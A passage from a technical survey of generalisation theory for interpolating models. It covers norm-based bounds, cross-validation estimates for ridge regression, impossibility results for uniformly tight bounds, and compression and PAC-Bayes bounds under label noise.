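As a predictor memorises more noise, its norm rises by almost exactly enough to offset the fall in its empirical risk. The bound is loosest for the true weights, which have memorised no noise. *Optimistic Rates* proves that, under benign conditions, minimising the training error subject to a limit on the norm gives a risk that tends to the Bayes risk for every limit at or above ‖w*‖. In simulations with 600 examples and about 12,000 weak features, both the true risk of ridge regression and the bound stayed nearly constant over this range, although the training error and the norm varied widely.

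The method also works where overfitting does harm. With half as many features as examples, ordinary least squares cannot interpolate noisy labels, and its risk tends to 2σ². The general theorem in *Optimistic Rates* gives this value exactly, but its error term shrinks only like n^(−1/4), while the actual risk fluctuates by about n^(−1/2). For 10,000 examples, these are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants. *Optimistic Rates* also proves that a uniform argument that uses only the size of the training error cannot generally achieve a faster rate, because some predictors with nearly the same training error as least squares converge only at the n^(−1/4) rate.

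### The same formula on repeated inputs

Bartlett and Long proved that no valid bound that depends only on the predictor, n and δ can approach the Bayes risk in every case where the interpolant's risk does. The norm formula does, so it must fail as a bound on some distribution, and their construction provides such a distribution.

Under the Gaussian distribution P, the learner has 1,000 distinct examples. Under the finitely supported distribution Q, it has about 1,386 draws, some of them repeated, but learns the same predictors with the same probabilities. The weak variance T is practically the same in both cases, so B²T/n, where B is the norm of the learned predictor, differs only because n does. The table gives all quantities as multiples of σ².

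| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Norm formula B²T/n | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Bayes risk | 0.83 | 1 |
| True risk | 0.84 | 1.42 |

The formula is accurate under P, but under Q it gives a value less than half the true risk and below even the Bayes risk. The extra draws increase n without increasing the norm, so they lower the formula's estimate of the risk, although their conflicting labels are evidence of noise.

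This does not contradict Koehler and colleagues' theorem, since Q is not Gaussian and the training error under Q is 0.279σ², not zero. Including the training error, as *Optimistic Rates* does, leaves the value under P unchanged and gives (√0.279 + √0.602)²σ², or about 1.70σ², under Q, which is above the true risk of 1.42σ². This formula can therefore be accurate under P and still be an upper bound on the risk under Q. The Gaussian theorem does not guarantee that it would be an upper bound for other distributions with repeated inputs.

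Bartlett and Long had asked whether tight risk bounds need detailed knowledge of the distribution. For Gaussian data, the learner can compute the bound without knowing the eigenvalues of the covariance, but the bound is valid only under an assumption about the whole distribution.

Ruling out repeated inputs is not sufficient. In the running example, suppose that half of the inputs have weak parts of squared length 190 and labels with noise variance 2, while the other half have weak parts of squared length 10 and labels without noise. The average squared length is still 100 and the average noise variance is still 1. But memorising noise adds little to the squared norm when the weak parts are long, so the squared norm is only about 54 and the formula gives 0.54, although the Bayes risk is 1. No input repeats, and the training error is zero. Using the largest squared length, 190, instead of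 the average raises the value to about 1.02. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the largest length as one possible reading of their conjecture. With independent noise and many weak Gaussian features, the choice between the average and the largest length makes little difference because nearly all weak parts have the same length.

### Beyond Gaussian inputs and linear features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, studied a two-layer network whose first layer is random and whose output weights alone are trained. The inputs lie on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is linear. They calculated the limits of three quantities as the numbers of examples and random features grow in proportion to d: the largest gap in a norm ball, the largest risk among interpolants in that ball, and the risk of the minimum-norm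 interpolant. The squared radius of the ball was 1.5 times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolant.

The table shows how these quantities change with m = n/d, the number of examples per input dimension, when there are very many random features. In the column for noisy labels, the noise variance has been subtracted.

| | Noisy labels | Noise-free labels |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in the ball | grows like √m | shrinks like 1/√m |
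| Largest risk among interpolants in the ball | stays constant | shrinks like 1/m |
| Risk of the minimum-norm interpolant | shrinks like 1/m | shrinks like 1/m² |

Restricting the class to interpolants makes a useless bound informative for nonlinear features too. With noisy labels, however, the bound still exceeds the Bayes risk by a constant. Koehler and colleagues attribute this to the size of the ball. In linear regression, interpolants with 1.5 times the minimum squared norm can have a risk of 1.5σ², so one would expect a constant excess. The excess may disappear as the ball's radius shrinks towards the minimum norm.

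Yang and colleagues obtained the growth rates by fitting lines to numerical values of their formulas, and they assumed two properties of random matrices without proof. Their model also omits feature learning, which is central to deep networks. Koehler and colleagues describe the extension to deep networks as an open challenge.

Barzilai and Shamir proved that the link between norm and noise in linear regression does not require Gaussian inputs. Their result covers norms based on p-th powers of the weights, for p > 1, and assumes only that the input coordinates are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. The smallest norm needed to fit a set of residuals with the weak features is then nearly proportional to the Euclidean length of the residual vector, so minimising the norm again amounts to a least-squares fit of the strong features. For Gaussian inputs this follows from rotational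 symmetry, which Barzilai and Shamir replace with a central limit argument. But they calculate the risk of the minimum-norm interpolant directly and give no uniform bound for other interpolants of similar norm.

The relation does not hold in their counterexample for p = 1, where the weak features take the values s and −s at random. There are exponentially many weak features, so every pattern of signs over the n training examples occurs. The smallest norm needed to fit the residuals is then their largest absolute value divided by s. Minimising this norm fits the strong features to reduce the largest error instead of the average error, which is why overfitting can be harmful here.

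A norm bound evaluated from the data can fail in this case. For p = 1, the formula multiplies the norm by the typical largest coordinate of an input, squares the product and divides by the training set size n. With weak features of size s, the product is at most the largest label error, whose square grows only like ln n. The formula therefore tends to zero as n grows, but the risk is always at least the noise variance.

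## 2021 to 2025: bounds and estimates that read the whole training set

The norm formulas hold only under assumptions about the inputs. Belkin's 2021 survey dismissed bounds that infer the risk from the empirical risk, whether the capacity term is a norm or something else. However, there is a simple counterexample to that dismissal if a bound may use the whole training set in any way.

Suppose someone randomises 80% of the cat-and-dog labels. The Bayes risk is then 0.4, and a useful bound on an interpolating classifier's risk must lie between 0.4 and 0.5. A learner with 10,000 labelled photos fits 8,000 exactly and keeps the other 2,000 for testing. If the classifier gets 42% of the test photos wrong, Hoeffding's inequality bounds its risk by 0.42 + √(ln 20 / 4,000), or about 0.447, with 95% confidence. This bound is inside the range, has no unspecified constants, and is valid for every distribution.

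### What a hold-out set costs

Belkin allowed for such devices in a footnote but called them a way to "cheat". They shrink the training set, because the learner cannot train on the test photos. In the 2018 experiments on MNIST with 10% noise, doubling the training set from 7,500 to 15,000 images lowered the Laplacian kernel's error by about one percentage point. At that rate, giving up a fifth of the training set raises the error by about 0.3 points. Hoeffding's inequality adds a larger margin, 2.7 points, and halving it takes four times as many test photos.

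A stronger objection is that the classifier interpolates only 8,000 of the 10,000 photos, so its empirical risk on the full set is 0.084 instead of zero. Retraining on all 10,000 gives a classifier that interpolates the full set but leaves no photos for testing. The old bound applies to the retrained classifier only if adding the other 2,000 photos does not make it worse.

More data usually helps, but it can increase the risk of an interpolating model. For example, if minimum-norm regression uses d = 12,000 independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the labels are pure noise with variance σ², the excess risk with n training examples averages σ²n/(d − n − 1). That is about 2σ² with 8,000 examples and 5σ² with 10,000, so testing the interpolant fitted to 8,000 examples would badly understate the risk of the one fitted to 10,000.

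### Leaving out one example at a time

Leave-one-out cross-validation reduces the training sample as little as possible. It removes example i, fits a predictor to the other n − 1 examples, records the squared error on example i, and averages these errors over all i. Because each predictor is tested on an example it was not trained on, the expected value of this average is exactly the expected risk after training on n − 1 examples, for any distribution.

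Refitting n times is slow, but for ridge regression with penalty λ there is a shortcut, which Patil, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Consistency of Cross-Validation Estimators for High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, write as

loo(λ) = (1/n) Σ ( (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) / (1 − Lᵢᵢ) )².

Here w is the ridge solution for the full training set, and L is the matrix that turns the training labels into the fitted values. For an interpolant, λ is zero and every term becomes 0/0. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) derived a shortcut for this case too. Both the residuals and the quantities 1 − Lᵢᵢ contain the same factor nλ, and cancelling it before setting λ to zero leaves

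loo(0) = (1/n) Σ ( αᵢ / [(XXᵀ)⁻¹]ᵢᵢ )², with α = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The αᵢ are the coefficients of the interpolant. Each one is the error the interpolant would have made on example i if it had been fitted without that example, multiplied by a known factor. The coefficients therefore contain information about error on unseen examples, even though the training errors are all zero.

The same formula works for kernel machines, with the kernel matrix in place of XXᵀ. For two photos with a similarity of 0.5 and labels 1 and −1, the coefficients are 2 and −2, and both diagonal entries of the inverse matrix are 4/3. The formula gives errors of 1.5 and −1.5. A direct calculation confirms the second error, since an interpolant of the first photo alone predicts 0.5 for the second, whose label is −1.

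In the linear example with 10,000 training points, ten strong features and a total weak variance of 100, each αᵢ is about a hundredth of the label error eᵢ, and each diagonal entry is about 1/100. Leave-one-out therefore approximately recovers the label errors, and the average of their squares is about 1, the noise variance. The interpolant's true risk is 1.001. With Gaussian noise, the estimate fluctuates by about 0.014 from one training set to the next.

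The leave-one-out estimate also distinguishes the two distributions in Bartlett and Long's proof, for which any model-dependent bound has nearly the same value. Under Q, the distribution with 2,000 possible inputs, half of the removed examples have no copy left in the training set, and their squared error averages about σ². The other half have at least one copy left, whose noisy label becomes the prediction and adds its own error. The overall average is 1.42σ², which matches the true risk. Under P, inputs never repeat, and each label is an average of one or more noisy labels, so its noise variance is 0.834σ². The leave-one-out estimate is about 0.84σ², which is also correct.

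### When cross-validation provably works

An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong for most individual training sets. Patil and colleagues proved that this does not happen for ridge regression under four assumptions:

- The labels are w*·x plus independent noise with mean zero and slightly more than four finite moments.
- The inputs are linear combinations of independent variables that have the same number of finite moments.
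- The eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance stay between two positive constants, and the length of w* stays bounded.
- The number of features divided by the number of examples tends to a constant.

They worked mainly with generalised cross-validation, which replaces the individual Lᵢᵢ by their average. Shinkyu (2026), in *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression*, gives its value for the minimum-norm interpolant, which in terms of α is n‖α‖² divided by the square of the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹. As the sample grows, the difference between this estimate and the true risk tends to zero with probability 1, as it does for leave-one-out. The convergence is uniform over a range of penalties that includes zero and some negative values, so choosing the penalty with the lowest estimate gives nearly the lowest risk in that range. In a simulation with 6,000 examples and 12,000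 features, both estimates followed the true risk closely throughout the range.

The theorem can be used without knowing the covariance, the noise level or w*. It also applies to the training set actually drawn, whereas most earlier results held only on average over training sets. But it is a limit theorem and gives no failure probability at a given sample size, so it provides an estimate but not yet a bound.

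Its assumptions also exclude harmless interpolation, because the ratio of features to examples stays bounded. With Gaussian features and the same ratio as in the simulation, even the ideal interpolant has an excess risk of about σ². Patil and colleagues expected that one could relax the condition on the eigenvalues but left this to future work. They proved that one can use the training set to estimate how much harm interpolation does in a setting where it is harmful.

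Other work has loosened different assumptions. Shinkyu allowed labels that are not exactly linear in the features, as long as the average squared deviation tends to zero. Patil, Rinaldo and Tibshirani (2022), in *Estimating Functionals of the Out-of-Sample Error Distribution in High-Dimensional Ridge Regression*, extended both kinds of cross-validation to estimate the full distribution of the prediction errors, not only their mean square. The results depend on the training method. *Failures and Successes of Cross-Validation for Early-Stopped Gradient Descent* studies early-stopped gradient descent, a close relative of ridge regression for which generalised cross-validation can fail.

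### No estimate works for every algorithm

Gastpar and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if, for every algorithm and every distribution, it is close to the true risk with high probability. They proved that no such bound exists in what they call an overparameterised setting.

Their definition of "overparameterised" is based on a finite collection of distributions rather than a parameter count. Each distribution has noise-free labels that some predictor in the class gets entirely right. The setting is overparameterised if no algorithm, given n examples from a randomly chosen member of the collection, can achieve a risk below α with probability at least 1 − β. In other words, too many labellings fit the training set but differ on new inputs.

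A class is estimable if a single function of the learned predictor and the training set is within ε of the risk with high probability, for every algorithm and every noise-free data distribution. For noise-free labels, a uniformly tight bound exists if and only if the class is estimable, because adding ε to a good estimate gives a tight upper bound.

Their main quantitative theorem concerns a class of large VC dimension d and n ≤ d/2 training examples. For any estimate of the risk, there is an algorithm and a noise-free distribution for which the estimate is off by at least (d − n)/(4d) with probability close to 1/2, up to terms that vanish as d grows. When n = d/2, this lower bound is 1/8.

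For example, let d be a collection of 20,000 photos, each permanently labelled "cat" or "dog" by a coin flip. The learner draws from d 10,000 times, with repeats, and so sees about 7,870 different photos. One algorithm has the correct labels built in and returns them, so its risk is zero. Another fits the photos it has seen and flips a coin for each of the remaining 12,130 or so, which gives it a risk of about 0.30.

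In both cases the predictor agrees with the training set, and its labels for the unseen photos are coin flips. The training set and predictor have the same joint distribution under both algorithms, so any estimate computed from them also has the same distribution under both. No number is within 0.15 of both 0 and 0.30. A valid upper bound must usually be at least 0.30 for both algorithms, which is much too high for the one with the built-in labels.

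This theorem does not apply to the hold-out bound because that bound uses information about the algorithm, namely which photos it ignored during training. Someone who sees only the final classifier and all 10,000 labelled photos cannot tell whether the classifier got 2,000 of them right by predicting well or by memorising them.

Gastpar and colleagues argue that their theorem applies to most familiar bounds, including those based on Rademacher complexity, norms and margins. In their margin example, the inputs are distributed uniformly over a sphere and labelled by a half-space. An algorithm biased towards that half-space returns it exactly and has zero risk. Yet with 10,000 inputs in 1,000 dimensions, the nearest input typically lies about 0.000004 from the boundary, so a bound that requires every input to be far from the boundary is useless.

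A bound can fail to be uniformly tight and still be informative on every problem that anyone wants to solve, because the theorem averages over all labellings and nearly all of them are random. Of the 2^20,000 possible labellings of the photos, fewer than 2^1,001 have a description of 1,000 bits or less. The description-length bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.19 for all of these, but they are too few to visibly affect the average. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one may reasonably consider uniform tightness unimportant, since people can check whether a bound is tight in their own case.

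### Learning well without being able to tell

Knowing the algorithm removes the confusion in the photo example, but it does not always help. In a small example with parity functions, the inputs are strings of three bits, and the label is 1 if the number of ones in certain secret positions is odd. The training set has two examples, 010 with label 1 and 001 with label 0. These show that the second position is one of the secret positions and the third is not, but they don't determine whether the first is.

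Suppose the algorithm ignores the first bit whenever the data allow it, and so returns the parity of the second bit alone. If the true label does not depend on the first bit, the risk is zero. If it does, the predictor is wrong on every string that starts with 1, and the risk is 1/2. The training set and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so any estimate computed from them, including leave-one-out, has the same value in both and is off by at least 1/4 in one.

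The general theorem of Gastpar and colleagues makes this a trade-off. Split the distributions of an overparameterised setting into two groups of equal size. Suppose that training sets from the two groups overlap enough that one can draw a pair, one from each group, which coincides with probability γ. If an algorithm achieves a risk below ε on the first group with probability at least 1 − δ, then every estimate misses its risk by at least (α − ε)/2 with probability at least

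η = (γ − 1 + 2β − 2δ)/2

on one of the groups. The proof counts the cases in which the two training sets coincide and the algorithm does well on the first distribution but badly on the second. Such cases have probability at least 2η, and in each of them the estimate must be wrong for one of the two distributions.

For parities, Gastpar and colleagues considered algorithms that train on at most d − 1 examples, where d is the length of the strings, and have a built-in preference for a suitable set of 2^n functions. No estimate of such an algorithm's risk is accurate to within 0.25 with a failure probability of 0.14 or less. In an analogue with 11 labels, the risk is either 0 or 0.91, and for every estimate there is a distribution on which, more than 40% of the time, it is off by at least 0.45. An estimate can therefore do only slightly better than a coin flip between 0 and 0.91, which would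 miss half the time.

A hold-out set would not help with these algorithms, because they need every example they have. With k examples set aside, at least 2^k of the preferred parities fit the rest, so the chance of picking the correct one is at most 2^(−k). With ten examples held out, that chance is less than one in a thousand. By comparison, holding out a fifth of the MNIST images lowers accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

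Networks can represent parities, and some specially designed networks can learn suitable sets of them by stochastic gradient descent, so the theorem applies to at least some networks. Parities are an extreme case, because changing any one relevant bit reverses the label. The theorem does not establish whether networks trained on photographs behave similarly, which has to be tested empirically.

Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to obtain tight bounds in overparameterised settings. One is to specify the distributions for which the bound is meant to be tight, as Koehler and colleagues do in their theorem for Gaussian inputs. The other is to make an explicit assumption about the algorithm, strong enough to imply that it cannot learn any group of functions of the kind in the trade-off theorem. An algorithm that sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 photos meets this requirement, since it cannot learn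 anything that requires all 10,000.

### Stable algorithms and conditional variance

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, turned to the question of which algorithms avoid the trade-off. They call an algorithm estimable on average over a family of distributions if some function E(S) of the training set S satisfies

P( |E(S) − risk| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

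where chance selects both the distribution, uniformly from the family, and the training set. E(S) may use full knowledge of the algorithm. The bound E(S) + ε is then correct, and at most 2ε too high, with the same probability. This is a weaker guarantee than validity for every distribution in the family, because the bound may fail badly on a few of them.

Estimating the risk can be easier than learning. In the example with 20,000 photos, no algorithm learns the coin-flip labels, but the memorising algorithm's risk is almost always within 0.01 of 0.30, so the constant 0.30 is an excellent estimate. But Gastpar and colleagues point out that having an accurate learning algorithm for the family does not guarantee a tight bound for every other algorithm. It does guarantee one if the inputs always have the same known distribution, because we can then run the accurate algorithm on the training set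 and calculate how often its predictor disagrees with the one being tested. If the input distribution is unknown, we may be unable to calculate that frequency.

The negative results concern algorithms that return a function from a preferred set F whenever one fits the data. In one theorem, F contains roughly 2^n functions for n training examples, and any two of them agree on about half of all inputs. For some family of noise-free distributions, every estimate of the risk is then off by nearly 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

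The reason is that n binary labels carry just enough information to single out one function among 2^n, and none to check the choice. If each wrong candidate matches each label independently with probability 1/2, an average of one wrong candidate fits all the labels, as the right one does. The algorithm then picks the right function about 63% of the time, and even the best estimate of its success is wrong in about 26% of cases. The algorithm is unstable because deleting one example roughly doubles the number of candidates that fit, and may make it choose a function that disagrees with its earlier choice on half of all inputs.

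Gastpar and colleagues also proved that every class of sufficiently large VC dimension d contains a set F with this defect, provided that n is at most √d/10. Every estimate then misses by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6. For 10,000 photos, d must be at least ten billion. They list the range of n between √d and d, where many practical networks would fall, as an open problem.

They also proved that a tight bound does exist if deleting a block of examples hardly changes the algorithm's risk. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) describes the estimate behind this result, which comes from retraining the algorithm without k of the examples and testing it on those k. This applies the hold-out method to an interpolant of the full training set. If adding the 2,000 test photos to the training set raises the cat-and-dog classifier's risk by at most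 0.02, the bound for the classifier trained on all 10,000 is 0.467, still within the range from 0.4 to 0.5.

A learning algorithm can interpolate noisy labels and still have this kind of stability, but it cannot have uniform stability, which limits the change in error on every input. Deleting a mislabelled photo from the training set can change the prediction for that photo from the wrong label to the right one. The risk barely changes if new photos are rarely similar enough to the deleted one for their predictions to change too.

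Stability has to be established, and the regression example with 12,000 features lacks it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tries to verify stability by computation instead of assuming it. It uses formal verification to enclose all the parameters that training could reach after changes to the data set. If the enclosed region is bounded, the method gives a bound on the expected generalisation gap.

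Gastpar and colleagues end by characterising estimability in terms of the conditional variance of the algorithm's loss. The same training set may come from several distributions in the family, and the algorithm's risk may differ between them. Given the training set, the estimate with the smallest mean squared error is the average of these possible risks, and its mean squared error is their variance. Let V be this variance averaged over training sets. By Chebyshev's inequality, this estimate is within ε of the true risk, with failure probability at most V/ε². Conversely, if some estimate is within ε with probability 1 − δ, then V is at most ε² + δ, because risks lie between 0 and 1 and the error is therefore at most 1.

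In the three-bit parity example, the risk is 0 or 1/2 with equal probability, so the conditional variance is 1/16 and the typical error is 1/4. For the memorising algorithm on 20,000 photos, the variance is below 0.00001. If the family contains only one distribution, the training set determines the risk, so the variance is zero for any algorithm. Whether a tight bound exists therefore depends on both the algorithm and the family.

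These negative results do not depend on label noise, which is their main difference from the 2018 argument. There, noise left little room for an imprecise bound, even on a single distribution. In the parity example, the labels are clean and the gap may be zero, but the training set is not enough to determine whether it is. Noisy labels do not by themselves make the gap hard to estimate. When a kernel machine's error on noisy digits changes by only a fraction of a point after a fifth of the data is removed, its risk can be estimated quite accurately from the training set.

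## 2021 to 2026: whether a bound can explain generalisation

A hold-out set can certify low risk even for a classifier that has memorised thousands of wrong labels, but it does not show why training produced a good classifier. Much of the disagreement since 2021 comes from researchers judging bounds by different purposes. To certify a predictor, a bound must be valid and lie below the error rate of guessing. To rank predictors, it only has to be lower for the better one. The spectral bound of 2017 could not certify anything, but the normalised margins behind it correctly ranked MNIST as easier than CIFAR10. To explain why a method works, a bound has to identify the properties of the method and the data that keep the risk low, even if nobody can compute its value. The effective-rank theorem for linear regression does this, although it depends on an unknown covariance.

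### Choosing one interpolant among many

In the 2021 survey, Belkin proposes that theory should stop trying to infer the risk from the empirical risk. All interpolating predictors have zero empirical risk and many predict badly, so a theory has to explain why training selects a good one. Belkin suggests that training has an inductive bias towards smoothness and selects the function that is smoothest, by some suitable measure, among those that fit the data exactly. Kernel machines do this, with the RKHS norm as the measure. Belkin calls the principle "a very pure form of the Occam's razor".

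The principle also suggests why adding parameters can help. As a model grows, its risk often falls, rises until the model is just large enough to fit any labels, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. Beyond the peak, a larger class contains all the interpolants of the smaller class and more, so its smoothest interpolant is at least as smooth. For a single example with features (3, 4) and label 5, a model that uses only the first feature needs a weight of 5/3, while a model with both features can use the weights (0.6, 0.8), which have length 1. Belkin illustrates the effect with random ReLU units and one input coordinate. The fitted curve is reasonable with 3 parameters, overfits badly with 30, and looks smooth with 3,000.

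Belkin acknowledges that this reasoning assumes the norm measures the right kind of smoothness. In Zhang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the interpolant with the larger norm had the lower test error. Even once a norm is chosen, the smoothest interpolant may predict poorly. Laplacian kernel interpolation always produces the minimum-norm interpolant, but its lasting excess risk on noisy data is much larger with one input coordinate than with 20. Smoothness therefore explains low risk only together with facts about the inputs.

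Belkin adds that the training data alone cannot show why one interpolant is better than another, since all of them fit equally well. Their training errors are indeed equal, but two rules for selecting an interpolant can have different leave-one-out errors, so the data can still help to choose between norms.

Wilson also emphasises a preference among predictors, and calls it a soft inductive bias because it favours some functions without excluding any. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty γw₁² + γ²w₂² + … on its coefficients, where γ is greater than 1. This penalises high powers of x more than low ones, so if the data lie on a line, the fitted polynomial will be close to a line. If the labels are noise and training gives enough weight to fitting them, the same polynomial fits the noise.

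Many researchers attribute the preference in neural networks to stochastic gradient descent. Wilson disagrees, citing experiments in which other ways of finding weights worked about as well. Large residual networks trained on the full data set at every step performed nearly as well as those trained on small random batches. Even "guess and check", which draws random weights until the training loss is low, gave competitive test errors. Wilson infers that weights that fit the data and predict well take up far more of the space of possible weights than those that fit the data but predict badly. In linear regression, by contrast, the algorithm matters, because gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution only from a suitable starting point.

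### A simple part and a spiky part

Bartlett and colleagues keep more of the classical theory. In their 2021 survey, they write an interpolant as f₀ + Δ, where f₀ is simple and predicts well, and Δ is a "spiky" part that makes the fit exact but hardly affects new predictions. One can build such a function by taking any good predictor f₀ and adding a narrow spike at each training input so that the prediction there matches the label. The singular-kernel averages of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov have this form.

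In minimum-norm regression, the split follows from the covariance of the inputs. In the earlier example, with 10,000 training points, ten strong features and a million weak ones, f₀ uses the strong features and Δ uses the weak ones. The table gives the squared errors as multiples of the noise variance, ignoring a slight loss of signal.

| Predictor | Training error | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| f₀ alone | 0.999 | 1.001 |
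| f₀ + Δ | 0 | 1.011 |

The training error and the risk of f₀ are almost equal, as classical theory predicts for a predictor with only ten weights. Adding Δ removes the training error and raises the risk by just 0.01. Classical theory does not explain why this increase is so small. The effective ranks explain it, because they show that the memorised errors are spread over so many weak directions that they have little effect on the prediction at a new input.

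Kernel machines can split in a similar way if their inputs have many independent coordinates. The simple part is then a polynomial of low degree, and terms of higher degree absorb the noise. For n between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the number of coordinates, Bartlett and colleagues give an upper limit on the harm from noise. For suitable kernels it is a constant times

σ²( d^k/n + n/d^(k+1) ).

With 100 coordinates, the bracket rises from 0.2 for 1,000 examples to about 1 for 10,000, then falls to 0.2 for 100,000. At 10,000 examples, there are about as many labels as products of two coordinates. That is too few labels to estimate the weights of these products, and too many for the products to absorb the noise harmlessly.

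Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that the decomposition extends to deep networks. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, propose a related split for networks whose features change during training. They track the vector of the network's outputs on all the training examples and divide its directions into a "signal channel", where training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", where it does not. They prove that errors in the reservoir cannot affect predictions on new inputs, because those errors produce no gradient and so do not change the weights.

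This result covers only the noise that training leaves unfitted. With squared loss, a network that fits every wrong label has reduced the loss in all directions that contain label errors, so none of these errors remain in the reservoir. For memorised errors, Litman and Guo argue instead that the effect of a real pattern on new predictions grows in proportion to the training time T. The systematic effect of noise is smaller by a factor of about √n, and the random fluctuations from small batches grow only like √T. This argument assumes that replacing a few training examples would hardly change the relevant gradients, a kind of stability condition.

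### Bounds from compressed networks

Wilson argues that the phenomenon calls for no new theory, and that understanding deep learning "does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." On this view, the researchers who were puzzled had looked at bounds that penalise the size of the whole class. The weighted version of the finite-class bound had existed for decades. With probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor h in a countable class, with weight P(h), satisfies

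R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

If a fixed decoder can reconstruct h from a file of C bits, a suitable choice of P makes ln(1/P(h)) at most C·ln 2 + 2·ln C. To evaluate the bound, one trains a network by any method, records its training error, compresses the network, and substitutes the file size in bits for C. If P reflects a poor guess about which predictors are likely, the bound is loose but still valid.

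PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from P, which is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) under Q. The divergence can be much smaller than ln(1/P(h)) if many similar settings of the weights work equally well, because Q can be spread over all of them instead of specifying one.

Such bounds can certify real networks. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy obtained nonvacuous bounds for networks trained on MNIST. Wilson reports that in 2022 Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network with millions of weights on CIFAR10 at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. Guessing has an error of 90%. With 50,000 images and no training error, the formula above gives a bound this low only if the network fits into a file of fewer than 500 bytes. Later bounds cover language models with billions of weights. Some recent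 bounds become tighter as models grow, because larger models can take up less memory after training and compression than smaller ones.

The evidence that Wilson cites for noisy labels is weaker. Dziugaite and Roy's bound was vacuous for a network trained on noisy MNIST labels. If those labels were completely random, a vacuous bound was correct, since the network could do no better than guess. Wilson also repeats Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR10 experiment with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic version of a kernel machine. As the share of altered labels grows, the process still fits them all, but its test error rises steadily and its marginal likelihood, the probability that the prior assigns to the training labels, falls. The marginal likelihood of a residual network also falls.

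The marginal likelihood enters a PAC-Bayes bound directly, so this result shows that the bound can rank the data sets by how noisy they are. Such bounds therefore pass Zhang and colleagues' test, which requires a bound to take different values for real and randomised data. But a trend in the marginal likelihood does not limit the error rate, and the 2018 squeeze argument concerns the numerical value of the bound.

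### The description length of wrong labels

Random label errors limit how low these bounds can go for an interpolating classifier. Suppose that one label in ten is wrong and the classifier fits all 10,000. Running the classifier on the training photos then reproduces every label, so a description of the classifier also describes the errors. No code fixed in advance can describe random errors at this rate in fewer than about 0.47 bits per label on average, even if it has the correct labels built in. The classifier therefore needs about 4,690 bits for the errors alone, and the penalty is at least √(4,690·ln 2 / 20,000), or 0.40. More data does not reduce this minimum, because doubling the training set also doubles the number of bits.

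A sharper formula is available for predictors without training errors. A predictor with risk R fits n random examples with probability (1 − R)^n. Setting this equal to P(h)δ gives the bound

R(h) ≤ 1 − (P(h)δ)^(1/n).

The table shows the lowest value that each formula can reach with a large training set, if the description wastes no bits at all.

| Wrong labels | Bits per label | Lowest value, general formula | Lowest value, zero-error formula |
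|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The general formula is vacuous once a fifth of the labels are wrong. The zero-error formula can stay below 0.5 at every noise level, so it could in principle meet the squeeze's weaker standard of beating guessing. But to do that with 10,000 photos and 40% of the labels wrong, the whole classifier would have to fit into about 9,995 bits. The errors would take up about 9,710 of them, leaving fewer than 300 bits for telling cats from dogs.

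Neither formula can show that interpolation is harmless. For MNIST with 10% noise, the same calculation gives a minimum of 39%, whereas the Laplacian interpolant's measured error was 11.4%. PAC-Bayes bounds have the same minimum if every predictor that Q can produce fits all the labels. The minimum is high because each memorised error lengthens the description, and the formula does not account for how few new photos that error affects. The norm-based bound for Gaussian data avoids this problem by assuming a distribution for the inputs.

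Compression would be better applied to the simple part of the predictor, f₀. Suppose f₀ fits into 1,000 bits and disagrees with 10% of the noisy training labels. With 10,000 photos, the general formula bounds its risk at 0.29, which tends to 0.1 as the training set grows. The interpolant's risk exceeds that of f₀ by at most the share of new photos on which the two disagree, which one can estimate from unlabelled photos. If this share is small, the combined bound comes close to the Bayes risk. But this requires finding a suitable f₀, which is an unsolved problem for deep networks.

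### A line of theory after its obituary

A 2026 retrospective on the random-label experiments is titled *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, where "theory" means the attempt to explain the performance of trained networks with bounds from statistical learning theory. The claim is fair for bounds that depend only on the hypothesis class, which cannot distinguish real labels from random ones. Later spectral bounds were little better, since they could grow with the training set while the test error fell. But the claim is too broad if it includes using bounds to certify a network's performance, which compression bounds have done on ordinary labels.

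Other researchers are still pursuing uniform bounds over smaller sets. Leroux, Marcus and Roger survey bounds that cover only the weight settings that training visits on its way to the final predictor. Nearly all of these bounds limit the gap to a constant times

√( (complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ)) / n ).

One measure of complexity uses the shortest tree of straight lines that joins all the visited points. It is the sum of the lines' lengths, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. A path whose points lie in tight clusters has low complexity. The dependence term measures how much the path reveals about the training set. Leroux, Marcus and Roger describe it as essentially intractable for stochastic gradient descent and for Adam, a popular variant, so nobody can evaluate the full bound for the training methods in common use.

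The most recent bounds in the survey replace the dependence term with a stability constant β, which limits how much replacing one training example can change the error on any input. For errors between 0 and 1, the topological version of the bound is at least 4β^(1/3). If β were 1/n, this minimum would be 0.11 for 50,000 examples, so a useful value is conceivable. But a classifier that memorises wrong labels does not meet this stability condition, for the same reason that it lacks uniform stability.

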